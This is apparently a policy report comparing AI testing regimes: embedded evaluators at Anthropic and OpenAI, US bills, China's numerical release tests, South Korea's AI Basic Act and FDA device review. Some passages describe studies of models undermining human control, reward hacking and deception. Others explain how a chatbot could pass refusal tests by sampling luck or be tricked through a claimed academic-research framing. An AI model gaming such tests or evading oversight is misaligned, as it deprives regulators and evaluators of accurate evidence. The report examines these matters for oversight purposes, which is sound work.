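Two of the signatories have already given outsiders access, and the terms show how much the Accord leaves open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

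METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. Anthropic also holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. It also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, a consultancy, and gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Their access may be similar, but bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish a warning but cannot order changes, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

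OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four participating organisations are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The programme also has rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and waiting periods for staff who move between OpenAI and the assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

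| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| Subject | The company's assessment of risks from its models | Whether models try to undermine their own safety training or human control | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
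| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited to reviewing certain internal tests |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Public reports, including on the limits of the work | Independent findings for the company and the public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions: whether training rewards a model for undermining control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, in which Transluce staff will judge whether OpenAI's tests are good enough to reveal problems such as reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly.

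OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more on 12 September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He finds OpenAI's claim that they satisfy the Accord plausible. If he is right on both points, the Accord requires less than OpenAI, one of its signatories, had promised two weeks before it.

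Narrow access limits what an evaluator can conclude. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. The public knows about this problem because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers could mistake an evaluator's failure to find problems for evidence that none exist. An audit law could guarantee the right to every auditor with little risk to trade secrets, since an auditor can state which records it did not see without revealing what they contain.

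According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace these promises with duties. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would require | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of the most powerful models must take part in federal testing before deployment | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
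| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers must hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Independent auditors must evaluate systems for important decisions about people if harm is plausible | Reintroduced in December 2025 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Large companies must assess the impact of systems for such decisions and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission | Reintroduced in June 2025 |

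The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the strictest bill on testing. The Department of Energy would run the tests, whereas under the 2023 order the developer chose and ran them. The tests would include attempts to break a model's safeguards that are at least as determined as those expected in the real world. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill makes participation the condition for release and does not itself set a score that a model must achieve.

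*The Great American AI Act* (2026), the bipartisan draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would address two of the Accord's weaknesses by having the government license the verifiers, who would also judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework at about the same time, and Altman met congressional leaders that week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

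The two civil rights bills are the only ones in the table aimed at systems such as the hiring tool. Under the AI Civil Rights Act, a developer would first examine whether its tool could plausibly cause harm, such as discrimination. If so, an independent auditor would have to evaluate the tool before release. That would go beyond the EU AI Act, under which the developer of a hiring tool assesses it alone. The bill would also give developers a duty that New York City gives employers.

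The White House (2026) has proposed its own legislative framework, which would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. This combination is the main obstacle to a compromise, because supporters of mandatory testing have little reason to give up state laws in exchange for voluntary audits. Any bill will also lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

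## China and South Korea: numerical release tests and general duties

China requires developers to test chatbots and other public generative AI services before release. A national standard sets numerical pass marks, and officials also run their own tests. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes broad duties on developers of AI for sensitive uses, covering risk, documentation and human oversight, but sets no pass marks. The government has suspended most checks for at least a year.

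### Which services need approval in China

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classifies them as a binding administrative measure issued jointly by seven national authorities, not as a statute. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the text in English. The rules cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public is exempt.

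Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules do not define that phrase, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice it covers every public-facing AI service, including chatbots and image generators.

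The duty therefore depends on who can use a system, not on how much harm its decisions can do. A chatbot that helps job seekers write their CVs needs approval, while a tool that an employer uses internally to rank those CVs normally does not, even though it affects the applicants more.

### How officials review a service

Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drawing on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Developers usually begin with an algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. Public generative services then go through a harder procedure, large model filing, in which the developer submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its data labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

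The developer also creates test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, so that officials can question the model before launch. If the answers do not satisfy them, the developer adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. Some lawyers said the regulator had outsourced these tests to other organisations. The interviewees disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing.

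The regulator does not publish what it tests, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected it to focus first on political and other forbidden content. One company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons (Euronews, 2024).

Scholars have disagreed about whether this procedure is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which amounts to licensing. Later evidence supports Sheehan's view. Pi and colleagues describe the system as pre-market approval and report that some app stores have removed apps without a registration number. A company that skips the procedure risks a forced shutdown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people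 responsible.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices, open to products that directly use a model already on file. These figures do not give a pass rate, because the regulator publishes only successes and developers that fail can keep trying.

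Developers submit detailed information to the regulator, which publishes only basic facts, such as the company's name and the algorithm's purpose, in batches of downloadable documents. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the technical details they receive.

### The pass marks in the technical standard

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025 and kept the main numbers, as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) shows. The standard is legally only a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing.

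The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", which includes promoting violence and spreading false information as well as inciting subversion. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

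| What the developer tests | Material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | All data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | The same data | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | A bank of at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
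| Answers, checked by software | The same bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | A bank of at least 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | A bank of at least 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130, so the developer decides what the remaining 870 questions cover. It must update all three banks at least once a month. The developer must also sample each source of training data, and may not use a source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy".

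A model that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, and about gender, age and health.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Its reviewers find 70 unsafe answers in 1,000, a pass rate of 93%, and its software finds 85 in another 1,000, a pass rate of 91.5%. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it must refuse, or 96%. These three results meet the standard, but the chatbot also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it must answer, or 6%. The standard requires a chatbot to meet every threshold, so this one fails until the company cuts those refusals to 15 or fewer, or 5%.

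Because both tests use average scores, they can miss a complete failure on one subject. If the banks contain the minimum number of questions on age discrimination, about 25 will turn up in the sample of 1,000 and about 12 in the sample of 300 that the model must refuse. A model that failed all of these questions and no others would score roughly 97.5% and 96%, and pass both tests.

A model can also pass by luck. If it wrongly answers 30 of the 500 questions it must refuse, its refusal rate across the whole bank is 94%, which is too low to pass. It would still pass on about one in six random samples of 300 questions, and the standard does not limit how many samples a developer may draw.

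*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, published in Bit Wise, cites the Chinese technology company NetEase for the claim that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to reach a refusal rate of 97%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator demands 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The published pass marks are therefore a minimum, and a developer cannot know in advance what will be enough.

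### What the Chinese tests leave out

The tests cover what a model writes but not whether it treats people equally when it makes decisions. A model that scored the same CV differently under two surnames could still pass, because it might never write a discriminatory sentence.

The standard also has no test for the dangers that the EU's Code of Practice and California's law target. The 2024 document told developers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for uses such as writing malware or creating biological weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. Some Chinese institutions do study such risks, but a developer's models can meet the standard without being evaluated for them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a government-affiliated institute's evaluation of 15 models that write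 code, which rated two as high risk.

Whether the tests count as adversarial depends on how hard the questions are. The standard directs developers to improve their models with questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", which fits the broad meaning of adversarial testing. But Bit Wise objected that the May 2024 draft relied on simple questions and answers and did not require anyone to try to trick the model, and the final version has the same design. A model can refuse a blunt question but answer it when the user claims to be doing academic research. The standard does require developers to monitor for malicious inputs once the service is running and to check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

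Under the 2024 document, a developer may run the assessment itself or hire an outside organisation, though industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired an outsider. If the developer does the work itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal assessments must sign the report. The officials who test models are independent of the developer, but they do not publish their criteria. China therefore has no compulsory independent audit against published criteria.

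The self-assessment has some features of a documented failure analysis. Pi and colleagues found that the regulator provides a separate template for each kind of algorithm and that every template covers risk reduction. However, the standard supplies the list of risks and does not require developers to estimate how likely or severe each one is.

Some evidence suggests that the system affects what chatbots say. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025, in which researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots safer on some measures, with less violence and pornography. This is consistent with what the tests measure, though blocked keywords and monitoring after release may explain part of the result. The rules on training data are harder to enforce. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions whether officials can enforce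 the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

### China's wider rules in late 2026

China still regulates AI mainly through administrative rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) notes that regulators have issued new rules for each generation of the technology, from recommendation algorithms to generated images, but that these do not yet cover AI agents.

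The revised Cybersecurity Law, a statute in force since 2026, mentions AI. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), its Article 20 directs the state to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment". The article gives developers no specific test. The same paper describes a framework for agents that is still under development. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. This would move China closer to rules based on use, and recalls would suit failures discovered after release.

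GB/T 45654-2025 extends beyond the release test, from the collection of training data to monitoring after launch. It requires developers to repeat their safety assessment after an important update but does not define "important", so a developer might treat a substantial change as a small one. Separate guidelines, updated in September 2025, cover emergencies involving generative AI.

### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

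South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act defines "high-impact" AI as a system that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a listed area. These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, the assessment of school pupils, and decisions about hiring and loans. The CV-screening tool that China's release test does not cover could therefore fall under the Korean law.

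The company first judges whether its own system is high-impact, and it can ask the government to confirm that judgment. The Act applies to companies that develop AI and to those that use it to offer products or services. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes four layers of rules. The Act sets the duties, a decree sets out how to apply them, ministerial notices specify what to document and when to file, and non-binding guidelines give checklists and examples.

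| Subject | Is it compulsory? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for managing risk and protecting users | Yes, for high-impact AI | The Ministry of Science and ICT, if it investigates |
| Human oversight | Yes, for high-impact AI | The ministry, if it investigates |
| Records of safety measures | Yes, for high-impact AI | The ministry, if it investigates |
| Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | No; the company must "make efforts" | Nobody has to approve it |
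| Safety and trustworthiness certification | No | A certifier, if the company applies |
| Extra safety duties for very large models | Yes, above the computing threshold | The ministry receives a report |

Cooley (2026), another law firm, explains that the compulsory records must cover what the company did to make the system safe and trustworthy. A documented failure analysis could satisfy much of this, but the Act does not prescribe a method or name adversarial testing. For example, the developer of a hiring tool might list hidden instructions in CVs as a risk, test for them and record the result. It might instead describe the risk in a sentence and add a filter without testing it, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for judging that inadequate.

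A company should carry out the impact assessment before it builds high-impact AI into a product or service. The law only requires it to make efforts, so a company that tried and gave up would be hard to penalise, and the government relies on incentives instead. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that the ministry plans to offer advice and money to companies that carry out assessments or seek certification. Public bodies must also give priority to high-impact products that have had an impact assessment. For a company that sells to the state, this priority could matter more than the money.

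The extra safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in California and New York. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and report to the ministry on what they have done. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-impact and above the threshold, in which case both sets of duties apply.

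The penalties are small and indirect. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry must therefore investigate and issue an order before a company with no risk management plan can face a fine.

### The first year of the Korean law

For at least a year from January 2026, the ministry is generally not opening investigations or imposing even those fines, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. It makes exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties still apply. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry rejected calls to suspend them.

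Critics think the delay defeats the law's purpose. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues in an analysis that the decree postpones the law's consequences and narrows its reach, and quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government replies that companies need time to learn the rules. It has published guidelines on how to identify high-impact AI, what companies must do and how to assess impacts, and it runs a help desk with a software industry association.

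The delay is harder to defend because the rules have remained unclear. In October 2025, CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the process for deciding which systems are high-impact. Six months after the law took effect, the Korean news outlet Edaily reported that the industry was still unsure about the criteria. In November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) described criticism that nobody could tell which company in a supply chain bears which duty. The same critics warned that the law lacks procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

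On 8 December 2026, the *Electronic Times*, a Korean newspaper, reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation had asked the government to extend the suspension, which is due to end in January 2027. The federation argued that fines would cause confusion while detailed criteria remained unsettled. Employers have an interest in a longer delay, but smaller companies and start-ups also told the newspaper they were not ready. Officials had said in January 2026 that they might extend the suspension, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

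South Korea's duties apply earlier than the EU's comparable duties, which start in December 2027. But without routine investigations for a year, there is little evidence of how many companies have written a risk management plan or how good those plans are.

### A narrow test with a pass mark or broad duties without one

China's numerical pass marks make some failures easy to establish. A developer whose chatbot refuses 18 of the 300 questions it must answer cannot claim to have met the standard. South Korea imposes a general duty to manage risk, so an official who thinks a hiring tool is too easy to manipulate has to argue about what adequate risk management means, and the company can reply that it has a plan and follows it.

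Chinese developers write their own test questions, which makes the number less objective. A model that scores 92% on difficult questions may be safer than one that scores 98% on easy ones. The regulator can reduce this problem by reading the questions and running its own tests on the model. If it also published results on a common set of questions, outsiders could compare models, but developers could then train their models on those questions.

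Korea's broad duties can cover failures that nobody listed in advance. For example, if recruiters began to trust a hiring tool's rankings too much, the tool's risk management plan should deal with that. The Chinese test examines only a model's training data and answers. Broad duties also suit harms that reviewers cannot judge from a single answer, such as a small bias across thousands of rankings. However, a company can comply with them only on paper, particularly while nobody is checking.

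Much of the strength of China's system comes from official approval rather than the percentages, because officials can keep a service off the market and could do so without a published number. South Korea could add numerical limits without adopting a licence. For example, it could require the developer of a hiring tool to set a maximum success rate in advance for attacks that use hidden instructions, measure the actual rate, and send the result to the ministry before release.

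The Chinese authorities also use approval before release to control political speech. Any government that can block a model without having to publish its reasons could misuse that power. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit this danger and save developers from guessing why a model failed.

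## Medical devices: review by the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public authority, examines the evidence for most AI medical devices before anyone may sell them. In the EU, private notified bodies do this work. The developer submits a file on the device's risks, software, accuracy and security, and must wait for a decision. Nearly all AI devices that the FDA authorizes qualify by resembling a device already on the market, often without a clinical trial.

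A hypothetical triage tool can illustrate the process. It analyzes head scans in a hospital emergency department and moves those that seem to show bleeding in the brain to the top of the radiologist's list.

### The three routes to market

The FDA's public list of AI devices contained 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 76% of them in radiology (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

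| Route | Which devices it is for | What the developer must show | AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already legally on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, without a comparison device | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical studies | 21 |

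A new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called its predicate, if it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Its technology may differ if the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. The triage tool's developer could name an earlier brain-bleed detection program as the predicate, even if the two programs use different models.

A device that passes De Novo review can become a predicate for later devices on the 510(k) route. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo decisions had led to 181 later clearances. An order that took effect in June 2026 added one De Novo category to the regulations: software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains that competitors can now use the less burdensome 510(k) route.

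Similarity can be a weak guarantee if the predicate was never well tested. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. Earlier research that Alshahrani cites traced many AI devices to predicates that contained no AI. But developers must also give the FDA evidence about the new device itself.

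### Binding rules and guidance

Some of these demands come from statutes and regulations, and others from FDA guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. This distinction matters less before a device is sold, because a reviewer who finds the evidence inadequate can put the application on hold. A developer that does not follow the guidance therefore needs a convincing alternative.

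| Subject | What binds the developer | What guidance and standards add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | A documented risk management process | The method in ISO 14971 |
| Software verification | Proof that the design meets its specification and users' needs | Which documents to submit |
| Performance | Tests named in the regulation for that type of device | Study design and results for different groups of patients |
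| Security of connected devices | Reasonable assurance that the device is secure | Penetration tests |
| Planned updates | The limits of the plan that the FDA authorised | What a plan should contain |

### Risk analysis under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The FDA recognises it but does not require it. Since February 2026, the agency's quality regulation has incorporated another standard, ISO 13485, which requires a risk management process and cites ISO 14971 as guidance.

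Under ISO 14971, the developer first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and reduces the risks that are too high. As under the EU AI Act, safer design takes priority over warnings. Finally, the developer judges the remaining risk as a whole and keeps updating the analysis after sale. Failure mode and effects analysis can be used for part of this process, but ISO 14971 also covers harm from a device that works as designed.

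The probability of harm is how often a dangerous situation arises multiplied by how often that situation injures someone. Suppose the triage tool misses 8% of brain bleeds, and one in 20 of the resulting delays causes serious harm. The risk is 0.08 × 0.05, or 4 in every 1,000 patients with a bleed. If the hospital has a radiologist read every scan within an hour, perhaps only one missed bleed in 100 leads to serious harm, and the risk falls to 0.8 in 1,000. The model is no more accurate than before, so the improvement depends entirely on the hospital following the rule.

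AI makes both parts harder to estimate. The error rate may be higher for patients underrepresented in the training data, and a radiologist who trusts the tool may read unflagged scans later than they would have without it. AAMI TIR34971, a separate guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, covers biased data, excessive trust and systems that change over time.

ISO 14971, like the EU AI Act, leaves the developer to decide what level of risk is acceptable. For a medical device, however, an FDA reviewer can reject that decision before the first sale.

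### Software verification and performance tests

Verification checks whether software meets its written specification. If the specification requires the triage tool to process a scan within three minutes, the developer runs scans through it, records the times and marks the test as passed or failed. In its guidance, the FDA asks for the software requirements, a description of the architecture, the system tests and a list of known, unfixed bugs. It asks for more detail, including tests of individual software units, if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone.

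A program can meet its specification and still read scans badly, so the developer must also test its performance. The regulation for radiology triage software requires test protocols fixed in advance, results for the software alone, and results showing that it makes triage effective. It also requires software documents, such as a hazard analysis. For some software that marks suspicious areas on an image, another regulation requires proof that readers perform better with it than without it. This is in effect a relative pass mark and does not set a minimum accuracy.

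The developer can often run such tests on stored scans, with radiologists rereading old cases, so no patient has to be treated with the tool's help. The FDA normally assesses the developer's results and does not rerun the tests.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what an application for an AI device should contain. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to explain the model's architecture, validate it across representative populations, address bias and plan for monitoring after release. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

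### Security and penetration tests

Since March 2023, a federal statute has required the developer of a device that can connect to the internet to provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The developer must also submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, supply patches, and list the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this material.

The statute implies adversarial testing by requiring an outcome, but it does not mention penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system as an attacker would. FDA guidance recommends these tests, along with tests that feed the device malformed data. In the guidance, the FDA also asks for a report on who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they attacked, for how long, by what methods and with what results.

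A tester of the triage tool might log in to the hospital network with an ordinary account and try to reorder the list of scans. This would test the software around the model, but not whether someone could fool the model itself by altering a scan in ways that a radiologist cannot see. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 discusses such attacks, as well as corrupted training data, but the agency has not finalised it.

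### Predetermined change control plans

A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new application. This rule suits a metal implant better than an AI model that its developer could improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the developer will make and test each one, and how they could affect safety.

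The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress explicitly authorised them nearly three years later. The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, puts the share of new AI clearances with a plan at about 10% by 2025 on its page *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*.

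Suppose the plan for the triage tool allows retraining on scans from new brands of scanner. The developer must test each new version on 500 scans not used in training. The new version must find at least 93% of the bleeds and leave at least 88% of the scans without bleeds unflagged.

- A version that scores 95% and 90% can go to hospitals without another review.
- A version that scores 96% and 85% cannot, although it finds more bleeds.
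- A version that also looks for skull fractures needs a new application, however well it scores, because the plan does not cover that use.

Unlike many AI laws, a plan of this kind includes a test fixed in advance, a numerical pass mark that a regulator has accepted, and a consequence for failing. Its value depends on how the developer sets the limits. If the plan allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall five points over five updates without violating the plan, unless it also set a fixed minimum. The developer also runs the tests itself, so instead of reviewing each update, the regulator trusts the company to follow the agreed procedure.

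### Software that the FDA no longer reviews

Some medical software does not go through FDA review, because Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the conditions for this exclusion. For example, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

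In January 2026, the FDA widened the gap with its revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate." The developer first judges whether only one option meets that standard, much as the developer of a hiring tool in the EU can judge that the tool qualifies for an exemption.

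Software that Congress excluded is not legally a device, and the FDA can bring it back under the device rules only by finding, in a formal order, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Other software may still be a device even though the FDA has chosen not to regulate it, and the agency could change that policy.

The FDA made two other changes in the same week. It said it would not focus on wellness products that measure signs such as blood glucose, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports. Withdrawing this advice did not change the binding rules.

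The triage tool still needs clearance because it analyses images. Most of the AI on the FDA's list needs clearance for the same reason, since so much of it is for radiology. The exclusions matter more for software that reads patients' records and suggests a diagnosis or treatment. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model, as a warning. Hospitals used it widely without FDA clearance. In an outside evaluation, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

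### What studies have found about validation

In 2024, researchers at the University of North Carolina published a review of the 521 AI devices the FDA authorised from 1995 to 2022. They looked for clinical validation, meaning tests of safety and effectiveness on real patient data. MedTech Dive reported that they found none for 226 devices, or 43%. Another 144 had retrospective studies and 148 had prospective ones, of which 22 were randomised trials. The first author, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, said that the law had not required such data for many of the devices.

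In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues examined whether anyone had tested if these devices improve patients' health. They linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The count of 34 devices is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, and the 2024 review found far more prospective studies (148) among less than half as many devices. Even if the researchers missed many trials, those measuring patient outcomes would still be rare.

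The developers' submissions to the FDA were not available to either study. The agency warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the public summaries leave out most of the information in an application. A device with no published validation may therefore have a thorough study in its FDA file. Doctors and hospitals cannot tell whether it does, which is a separate problem from a lack of testing.

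### Do untested devices fail more often?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it.

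A newer study gives a weaker result. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled.

| Group | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
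| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

In the first two rows, the risk of recall is two-thirds lower for devices with a clinical study, but most of that difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no warning signs in the safety databases, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Hardware was a much stronger predictor of recall. A company may recall a scanner that contains AI because of a faulty part unrelated to the model.

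Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their larger effect. The two studies also drew on largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. They make it plausible that validation prevents some recalls, but they do not establish how many. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company recalls a device only after somebody notices a fault. A triage tool that missed bleeds in one group of patients might never appear in the recall data.

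### Does review before sale close the gap?

The best evidence that review catches problems comes from a dispute over whether to reduce it. In October 2025, a representative of Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of such software from 510(k) review. The exemption would have let a manufacturer that already had a clearance release further products without review if it monitored them and trained users.

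The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the agency's most telling point. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one category of detection software, each time partly because of flaws in the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants had obtained clearances before. Under the EU's internal control procedure or Colorado's new law, nobody outside the company would have read those tests before release. The holds do not show how many of the products were unsafe, since some of the flaws may have been in the test method or the paperwork.

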